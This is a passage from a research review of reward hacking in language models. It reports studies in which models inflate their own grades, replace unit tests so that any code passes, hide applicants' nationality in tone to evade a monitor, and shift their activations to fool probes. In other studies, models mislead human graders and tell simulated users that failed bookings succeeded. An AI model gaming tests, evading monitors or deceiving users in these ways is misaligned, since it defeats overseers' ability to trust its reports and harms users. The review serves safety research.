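When Llama graded its own summaries and received the grade as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. When self-grades were the reward, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When the reward did not depend on self-grades, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries, but close to zero or negative on the other two tasks.

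The reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation on summaries, and the rest occurred without any incentive. Some of the rest may come from ROUGE, the external score for summaries, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference summary. A good summary in different words can therefore score low.

Africa and Ting also prove that a model in this position does best by giving itself full marks. If honest work earns at most $r$ per step and a top grade always earns 1, giving itself the top grade earns at least $1-r$ more, no matter how much later rewards count. A model can still do the task while inflating its grades. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic, but Llama mostly abandoned the tasks. Training reinforced each answer together with its grade, so a bad answer followed by a high grade also became more likely.

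Separating the grade from the reward removed the model's immediate incentive to inflate the grade. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might still inflate the grades it gives itself, because it might expect them to affect whether people trust it, whether developers deploy it, or which data they train it on next. The experiments did not test whether this happens.

### Rewarding each step without the later ones

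A model can also influence its grade indirectly, by doing something early in a task that makes a later evaluation easier to pass. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to remove the incentive for such plans. They distinguish single-step gaming from multi-step gaming, in which at least two steps are necessary and none is enough alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ with its own reward and the rewards that follow it:

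$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It credits the action only with

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The training algorithm is short-sighted, but the overseer is not, so the model can still learn to prepare for later steps if the overseer sees why the preparation helps. Unlike in decoupled approval, the overseer scores the action that the model takes.

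For example, a model might write tests for a program and then write the program. It gets a score of 0.9 for any set of correct tests, and later another score for passing them with its program.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Ordinary credit for the tests (γ = 1) | MONA's credit for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too simple | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
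| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training rewards the simple tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes this incentive, even though the overseer never noticed that the tests were too simple.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A second model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. They told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it otherwise did too well for training to improve it. With ordinary training, it wrote simple tests and earned a high observed reward, but did poorly on hidden, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned a lower observed reward but did better on the hidden tests. Both methods had the same rewards to learn from, and the result held over ten runs of each.

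In a second task, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It made an English applicant's finances sound worse than identical finances for a Welsh applicant, and the monitor almost never penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's accuracy fell sharply. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to it.

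It is less clear that the monitor's penalty taught the model to hide the information. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They suspect that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality before training. Whatever the reason, the monitor failed to detect the hidden information.

### What MONA leaves, and what it costs

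MONA does not address gaming within a single step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises the expected test cases and returns the stored answers, and a chatbot could still flatter the user in one reply. The model also has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval by making its current action look more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

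The overseer also has to base approval on a prediction of what an action will lead to, without observing the outcome. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's judgement of the summary with the outcome when a frozen copy of the model used that summary to make the loan decision. The first model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Even a forecast can cause this problem if the forecaster is too good at predicting the reward. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet that the summary will lead to a high score, without mentioning that the developers would object.

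A model trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. Training on those experts' approval would have discouraged the move. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current models, because they think monitoring and fixing individual problems is sufficient. They think MONA may become necessary when models find strategies that people can't evaluate.

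In a third experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. The short-sighted agent did not block the camera, but agents that planned further ahead did. When approval was less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, which narrowed the range of planning horizons at which it would do the task without tampering.

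*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up this grid experiment. Using the original data, Heath confirmed that ordinary PPO training led to tampering in 91.5% of episodes. MONA led to no tampering and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of episodes. This check of the published result did not independently repeat the training.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with a learned one, which subtracted the predicted probability of tampering from the predicted probability of intended behaviour. The best agent never tampered, but it did the task correctly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath acknowledges that an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to tamper, so the experiment can't show whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer.

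### Why models turn to tampering with their tests

MONA limits what training can reward. Another approach keeps the training objective unchanged and adds a monitor, a second system that checks for reward hacking (the usual name for both gaming and tampering). Two groups studied monitors in coding tasks where the model could replace the official tests with its own.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems. A program that ran earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. Within the first ten training steps, both models tried replacing the tests, but this usually didn't work because their programs couldn't pass the new tests either. They then went back to solving the problems honestly. After about 25 steps, they started replacing the tests again, this time with ones that any program would pass.

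Wu and Tang attribute the tampering to honest solutions being too rare for training to sustain them. When they limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, tampering became dominant sooner. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to tampering, though Llama still did.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the same pattern with Qwen3-4B. Without a monitor, tampering took over in all training runs on hard problems and in 60% of runs on easy problems. It also started about 70 steps later on the easy problems. Doubling the length of the easy runs changed little, so the easier problems seem to have prevented tampering in some runs instead of just delaying it.

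Both groups cite Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that models that learn to hack rewards can become misaligned more broadly. Wong and colleagues add that earlier studies, including Anthropic's, had to encourage the hacking through prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties, which may limit how well those results transfer. Hacking emerged in Wong and colleagues' own environments without such encouragement.

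### Penalising what a monitor flags

Wong and colleagues compared two kinds of monitor. One was a language-model judge that scored each response for signs of reward hacking. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it writes. They set each monitor's threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of honest responses on test data, and subtracted a penalty from the reward of every flagged response.

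When hacking is rare, even a 5% false-positive rate can mean that most penalties fall on honest work. If 1% of 10,000 responses tamper with the tests and the monitor catches 68% of them, it flags 68 responses correctly and 495 wrongly.

The penalty can still work if it makes tampering pay less than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3. Successful tampering earns 3.5 before the penalty, and an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time:

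$$\text{tampering: } 3.5-0.9\times3=0.8$$

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.5+0.35\times3-0.1\times3=1.25$$

By the same arithmetic, tampering would earn more reward than honest attempts if the monitor were right less than about 82% of the time. If honest attempts succeeded 60% of the time, the two would earn the same reward at an accuracy of 70%. This may partly explain why easier problems also helped in runs with a monitor.

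Both monitors did much worse than this arithmetic suggests, and most of the runs with a penalty still ended in tampering. Wong and colleagues compared them with simulated monitors that gave the right answer except for errors inserted at random. A simulated monitor with 90% or even 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor tends to make the same mistakes repeatedly, so the model can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors.

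### How training against a monitor degrades it

When the probe was used, the model first tampered in ways that the probe already missed. Later, the model's activations changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower suspicion score than it would have given using the original model's activations. The reward was enough to cause this shift, even though the training algorithm gave the model no direct access to the probe.

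The judge also became less accurate. Tampered responses more often included an explanation after the code (29%, compared with 5% without a monitor) or printed test results (21%, also up from 5%). Both features were only weakly correlated with the judge's accuracy (about −0.03), so they explain very little of the decline. Code comments had a stronger correlation (−0.12) but did not become more common.

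Using other judges didn't solve the problem. In three runs where the original judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points on the same responses. Developers who check one judge with another may therefore miss the tampering. More capable judges held up better during training, although all the judges performed about equally well beforehand. The model solved 19.4% of the problems after training against the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against the original judge. Letting the judges reason before answering helped one judge and made another worse.

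Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on examples from three earlier runs of the same task. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, tampering did not take over and the activations did not shift. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed tampering, but the activations shifted as much as they had with the first probe, so a low rate of tampering does not show that a monitor is still reliable.

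### Penalise, drop or rescale

Stronger penalties prevented more tampering but caused larger shifts in the activations. Under weak penalties, the model kept tampering without evading the probe, because tampering was still worthwhile. In the harshest setting, where the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers that kept the probe's score low.

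The alternative is to drop flagged responses from training, so that the model learns nothing from them. Dropping responses flagged by a probe eliminated the shift in activations, but tampering that the probe missed still earned the full reward and continued to spread in some runs. Dropping responses flagged by a judge had no benefit.

A developer can also keep flagged responses and rescale their rewards, as Wu and Tang do. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, one about taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other about doing the job properly, and used 60 of them to find a "shortcut" direction in the model's activations. (The other 20 were for testing.) For each response they calculate $z$, which is how far its score along this direction is above the average for its group, in standard deviations. If $z$ is positive, they replace the reward $r$ with

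$$r' = r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Since σ(z) is above one half for any positive $z$, the setting they chose, α = 2, does more than reduce the reward. It makes the reward negative for every response with an above-average shortcut score. A tampered response with $z=1$ falls from 3.5 to about −1.6. At α = 1 it would keep a reward of 0.9, which probably explains why Phi-4-mini still tampered in 84% of cases at that setting.

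The researchers evaluated the trained models with access to the tests, to see how often the models tampered with them, and without access, to see how many problems the models could solve.

| Training method | Phi-4-mini: tampers | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama-3.2-3B: tampers | Llama-3.2-3B: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Blocking the shortcut direction as the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
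| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward rescaled by shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Rescaling worked best among the interventions, but keeping the tests out of the model's reach worked far better. Wu and Tang agree that restricting access is usually simpler, and they gave the models access only to study what happens. Monitors matter more for loopholes that nobody has found or that developers can't close.

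Wu and Tang's description of their method is probably incomplete. They write that they take the activations at the end of the prompt, but these would be identical for every response to that prompt, so no response could score above its group's average. They also confirmed that ordinary training and training with tampering left the shortcut direction almost unchanged, but they don't report the same check for models trained against the shortcut score, which is the situation in which Wong and colleagues saw activations shift.

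### Monitors for flattery and invented facts

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned to two tasks with less obvious loopholes. In the first, the model answered medical questions. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's incorrect diagnosis, and it learned to agree with patients too often. In the second, the model wrote short biographies. It earned points for detail, accuracy and quality, and it learned to add many invented facts.

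They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more reward hacking, accepting more false positives. They also added easier problems and used a stronger judge. With probes, they dropped flagged responses instead of penalising them. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of reward hacking compared with no monitor.

| Task | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | −22.4 | −23.2 |
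| Biographies | −9 | −86.2 |

In the medical task, this lowered the rate to that of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. The improvement was very large for the biographies, where the original judge had made no difference. The biography probe had caught 68% of inventions in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during the runs. The researchers already knew what each model would learn to do, which made it much easier to choose and test a monitor. They also used only one small model, which answered without reasoning first.

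### When a bias comes with better answers

A model can shift its future rewards even when every grader is careful and nobody touches the scoring program, because graders usually compare answers that the model wrote. If its better answers happen to share an unwanted feature, graders will keep choosing answers with that feature. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, call this alignment tampering, even though the model doesn't have to intend it and the graders choose correctly.

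The comparisons show which answer is better but not why. Suppose good answers always contain the word "AI" and bad ones never do. A reward model that gives 2 points for quality and none for the word fits the comparisons as well as one that gives 1 point for each. The second model would reward the word even in answers where it adds nothing.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that did not, with about equal probability. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the higher-ranked answer mentioned AI and the lower-ranked one did not. The reverse was true in 0.12%. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

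When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't mention AI 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the answer that mentioned AI in 77% of such pairs. Training the language model against that reward model with PPO raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%, and DPO had the same effect. Picking the best of 16 answers, without further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%.

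The same thing happened in best-of-N selection with nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands, and statements about the model preserving itself. It also happened when Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models that preferred answers without the word "AI". These reward models still chose the answers that mentioned AI, and they were correct to do so because those answers were better. Correcting the reward models would not fix this version of the problem, which lies in the set of answers they are given to choose from.

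The effect depends on the strength of the link. With best-of-16 selection, the word's frequency still rose from 11% to 33% when answers with the word were only slightly better, but it didn't rise when they were no better. The comparisons can also pass the bias on to models that never had the link. Training two ordinary models against reward models fitted to the biased comparisons raised the word's frequency from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

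### Attempts to separate bias from quality

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models that other researchers designed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is designed to discard irrelevant information, WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and RRM is trained on additional pairs that help separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The table shows the results of PPO training. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

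| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

The two that limited the bias also limited the improvement in quality. An uncertainty penalty would probably not help either, because reward models trained on these comparisons would score the word similarly.

Collecting new comparisons from the trained model seemed to work better, because the bias rose much more slowly by the fifth round. Nearly all the new answers contained the word by then, so it no longer distinguished the better answer from the worse one. But the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in that round.

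Hahm and colleagues also propose a test for the problem, which samples 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether the model's activations form two separate clusters, one with higher rewards than the other. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. The most common pair of words in the flagged prompts was "can you". However, the test had a false-positive rate of 56% when used to find the prompts that trigger the bias, which is too high for practical use.

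Hahm and colleagues created their links deliberately, so they leave open whether links this strong arise in ordinary training. But a small amount of such data may be enough. When 5% of the pairs in an otherwise normal dataset had the bias only in the better answer, best-of-N selection amplified the bias about as much as it did with the original biased data.

Once developers identify a bias, they could ask graders to compare answers that differ only in that respect, like the matched pairs Hahm and colleagues used to test their reward models. This should stop a reward model from learning the bias, but it doesn't change which answers the language model writes. If all its good answers contain an advertisement, even an accurate reward model will give the highest score to an answer with an advertisement. Developers would also need to add good answers without one.

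## Studies of people and simulated users as graders

In the experiments on alignment tampering, training went wrong even though the graders chose the better answer. Graders also make mistakes, and a policy trained on their judgements may learn to write answers that cause more mistakes. Researchers can measure this on tasks with known answers by checking whether the answers graders approve are correct.

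### Judging an answer in a few minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a model gets a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. The correct answer comes from three to five people who read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

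They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, a pilot study showed that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the training reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

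People then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

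| Training reward | Rise in approval of all outputs | Wrong outputs that graders approved | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

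The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. The paper's headline increases in false positives, 24.1% and 18.3%, are percentage-point differences between the first and last rows. Graders approved 41 of every 100 wrong reading answers before training and 65 afterwards. Both rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't measure how often a typical answer misleads someone.

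The untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a grader wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a grader wrote. They were also harder to read, so graders relied on tests even more. In one example, the grader caught the errors in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed those in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more relevant and its arguments more consistent.

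Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. This raised the share of correct outputs and added far fewer false positives, so the flawed rewards seem to have caused most of the problem.

### Reward models that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the training code for the reading task. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 86% to 88% of them insufficient. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage.

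The model therefore had to guess most answers, and the reward could depend only on how good an argument sounded. In a rerun of the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, this time giving both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. With the passage available, it was apparently easier to earn reward by answering correctly than by defending a wrong answer.

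Chandna and colleagues attribute the original gaming entirely to the missing text. But when they put the faults back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. By their definition the gaming had disappeared, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have helped remove it. Their definition is also narrower than the problem that Wen and colleagues studied. If the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the arguments may still have become more persuasive. Only another study with human graders could settle that, and Chandna and colleagues did not run one.

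An earlier version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning software commonly truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate graders who have no time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice, and that human judges in the earlier research it follows had other ways to check an argument.

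The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

The dispute is about how often ordinary training produces such a model, and it does not affect the measurements of the human graders. Those graders approved many more wrong answers from a model whose reward had ignored the evidence, even though they could see the evidence themselves. The reading result is therefore best taken as a warning about graders and reward models that see too little, the situation that Lang and colleagues' theorems on deceptive inflation describe. It provides little evidence about a newer model trained with the full text.

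### Training on the ratings of simulated users

A paid grader is usually a stranger to the model. A user who talks to it reveals much more, and developers can collect that user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from such ratings. (Carroll, who co-led this work, is also one of the critics of the study with human graders.)

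The researchers used language models to simulate users, because training a model to manipulate real people would have been unethical and expensive. In each round, the simulated users talked to the current model and rated the conversations. The training algorithm, KTO, then made behaviour from the best-rated conversations more likely and behaviour from the worst-rated ones less likely. KTO can learn from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

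The trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, began with almost entirely harmless behaviour. Within a few rounds it had learned to exploit each kind of user:

- When a booking tool failed, users gave poor ratings if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- Users who wanted support for drug use, theft or violence rated encouragement highly, and the model learned to encourage them.
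- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful had a good experience if they did it, and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users with strong political opinions liked agreement, and the model agreed with even the most extreme views.

Williams and colleagues admit that the third set-up is unrealistic. For the second, they also tested a version in which only some users were vulnerable, meaning that they would reward bad advice. The model's instructions included a few facts about each user, which implied that the person either was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made their own decisions. With only 2% of users vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It could learn this without an explicit description of anyone as gullible, because other differences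 between the two groups were enough.

Average ratings can hide this. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate cautious advice 3 out of 10 and encouragement 9, while everyone else always gives an 8. If the model learns to encourage the vulnerable users, its average rating rises from 7.90 to 8.02. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same before and after training.

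### Safety data and vetoes

As one of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. The harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the model looked safer on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them might have concluded that the remedy had worked.

They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. They tried a simple instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a low threshold, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These vetoes often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which the judge was less likely to recognise as harmful.

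In the conversations about drugs and theft, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. Wong and colleagues later found something similar with coding tasks, where dropping the responses that a judge flagged had no benefit.

The simulated users were built to be exploitable, so these experiments show what training on such users' ratings can do, but not how common such ratings are. Williams and colleagues think paid graders are harder to exploit because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge it. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on graders in general. This protection weakens when graders hold the conversations themselves and reveal their views while doing so.

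### Eleven models in three kinds of conversation

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were vulnerable. A separate language model scored how harmful each response was, and the researchers recorded how much more harmful a model became towards vulnerable users than towards the others.

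When the chatbot acted as a therapist, larger models learned much less targeted harm (a correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap in harm). Larger models learned more when a general chatbot advised on risky behaviour (+0.81), as they did on political questions (+0.72). These correlations come from only eleven models, five of which belong to one family.

The therapy and advice settings both involve a user who is considering something harmful, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the clear link between size and greater harm. They then added explicit descriptions of vulnerable users and removed differences in writing style, and larger models became safer than smaller ones, much as in the original therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit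 sign of vulnerability, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user who merely sounds eager for approval.

The paper's title attributes these differences to safety training, but most of its comparisons vary model size. The direct evidence about safety training comes from two 7-billion-parameter models that had not been trained as chat assistants. In the therapy setting, they learned about as much targeted harm as the smallest chat models, while chat models of their own size learned little. Eshuijs and colleagues did not make this comparison in the other two settings, so it is unclear whether safety training itself made matters worse there.

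The choice of algorithm may also matter. The earlier study used KTO to train on the best and worst 10 of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could still enter training if a user loved it. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares a few answers to the same prompt, so a model that almost never writes harmful answers has few to reinforce. But a model's initial behaviour did not predict the outcome. Three Qwen models began with no gap in harm, and one of them, with 4 billion parameters, ended with a larger gap than the two smallest models in the family.

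### How far conversation can move people

Simulated users change their minds because researchers instruct them to. Experiments on persuasion test whether real people change their minds too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI with laypeople, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

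The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In another experiment, participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, 14.7 points more than the canvassers did. Among other things, it gave concrete facts about what a donation achieves. These conversations were typed, and canvassers might do better face to face, but graders of language models also mostly read text.

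*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to promote one side. In one condition, the model was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, it had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

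Conversation with the model changed beliefs and choices most in finance, less in public policy and least in health. Results from one country did not reliably hold in another, and India differed most from the other two countries. In health, the model that had not been told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The cards were unusually persuasive there, possibly because they were presented as reviews from other consumers.

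In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained a manipulative technique when its instructions asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two conditions often changed beliefs and behaviour equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes, and messages that disparaged other people with larger ones, though the researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests. A monitor that counts manipulative phrases in answers could therefore miss the answers that influence a grader most.

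Akbulut and colleagues prompted the model and did not train it on participants' ratings. The comparison with canvassers doesn't isolate the effect of such training either. Both studies suggest that a model could influence a grader's judgement, but neither shows that training on ratings would teach it to. Participants also had weaker reasons to resist than a grader whose job is to find mistakes, but a grader usually has less at stake than someone giving away their own money.

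### More time and a second opinion

In the study by Wen and colleagues, graders made more mistakes on programs the model wrote after training, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. For answers to reading questions, they used their full three minutes with both versions of the model. More time might still help, because a grader with an hour instead of ten minutes could run dozens of tests on unusual inputs.

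Giving judges more time helps only if the training reward reflects their better judgements. The specialised reward model for the reading task was trained on judgements made with no time limit, and it still led to the 24.1-point rise in false positives. Careful judgements could not make the model accurate when it had no access to the text they were based on.

Graders can also judge a debate in which two people or models argue for different answers. The evidence on difficult reading questions is mixed. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that two-turn debates did not help people, but Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that debate helped judges identify the correct answer. Other researchers have used language models to critique answers, write tests for programs or break problems into smaller parts.

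Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most tests of these aids did not include subtle, misleading errors. A critic that catches careless mistakes may be much less useful against a model that has learned in training to avoid them. In their own experiment, a probe detected deliberately planted faults in another model's code almost perfectly but did little better than chance on wrong programs from their trained model. A fair test of critiques or debate would use answers from a policy already trained against unaided graders.

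### When the experts disagree

Developers can also hire specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four language models to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then rated each answer on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and potential harm.

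The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the scale, and a common guideline calls anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on attention-deficit disorder.

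Interviews showed why the psychiatrists' ratings differed. The first began by asking whether an answer could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about whether the answer suited the user's culture and circumstances. They differed most over whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. The third wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and gave 92% of the answers a 2 on that scale, including 96% of those that the first had given a 4.

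An average of 3 would match neither view. Estimating a β for each psychiatrist wouldn't help either, because Freedman and colleagues' method assumes that all graders share one standard.

However, the low reliability figures may overstate how hard it is to train on comparisons. The reliability measure treats one rater being consistently stricter as disagreement, but that strictness cancels when the rater compares two answers. Differences in what the psychiatrists wanted from an answer would not cancel, and the interviews suggest that they often wanted different things. Jafari and colleagues collected only ratings, not comparisons, so their figures don't separate the two causes. The study also had only three raters, who saw a single message and reply without knowing what happened next.

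Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving such disagreements instead of averaging them. A developer could, for instance, train separate reward models for different standards and then decide openly which to apply. Persuasive errors could still mislead graders, however.

### Ratings after the consequences

Some of the simulated users gave high ratings only because they rated too early. A traveller who wrongly believes a flight is booked is satisfied until the day of departure. If developers collected the rating after the trip, a false confirmation would earn a very low score.

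The delay before rating would have to be long enough for the harm to appear. The users whom the model encouraged to try something harmful also rated it after acting on its advice, but they had enjoyed the experience and had not yet been harmed. Their later ratings made the training worse. The harm from advice about smoking might take decades to appear, which would be too late to train the same model.

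Delaying the rating would also fail to expose the subtler behaviour that the model learned in the booking task under the judge's vetoes. If the model talks a user out of a trip, the user never goes to the airport and so never finds out that the booking tool failed. To rate the model accurately, the user would need to see the record of the failed booking, however long they waited.

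## Reports from deployed systems and developers

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after training it partly on early ratings of this kind. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

### A useful signal with too much weight

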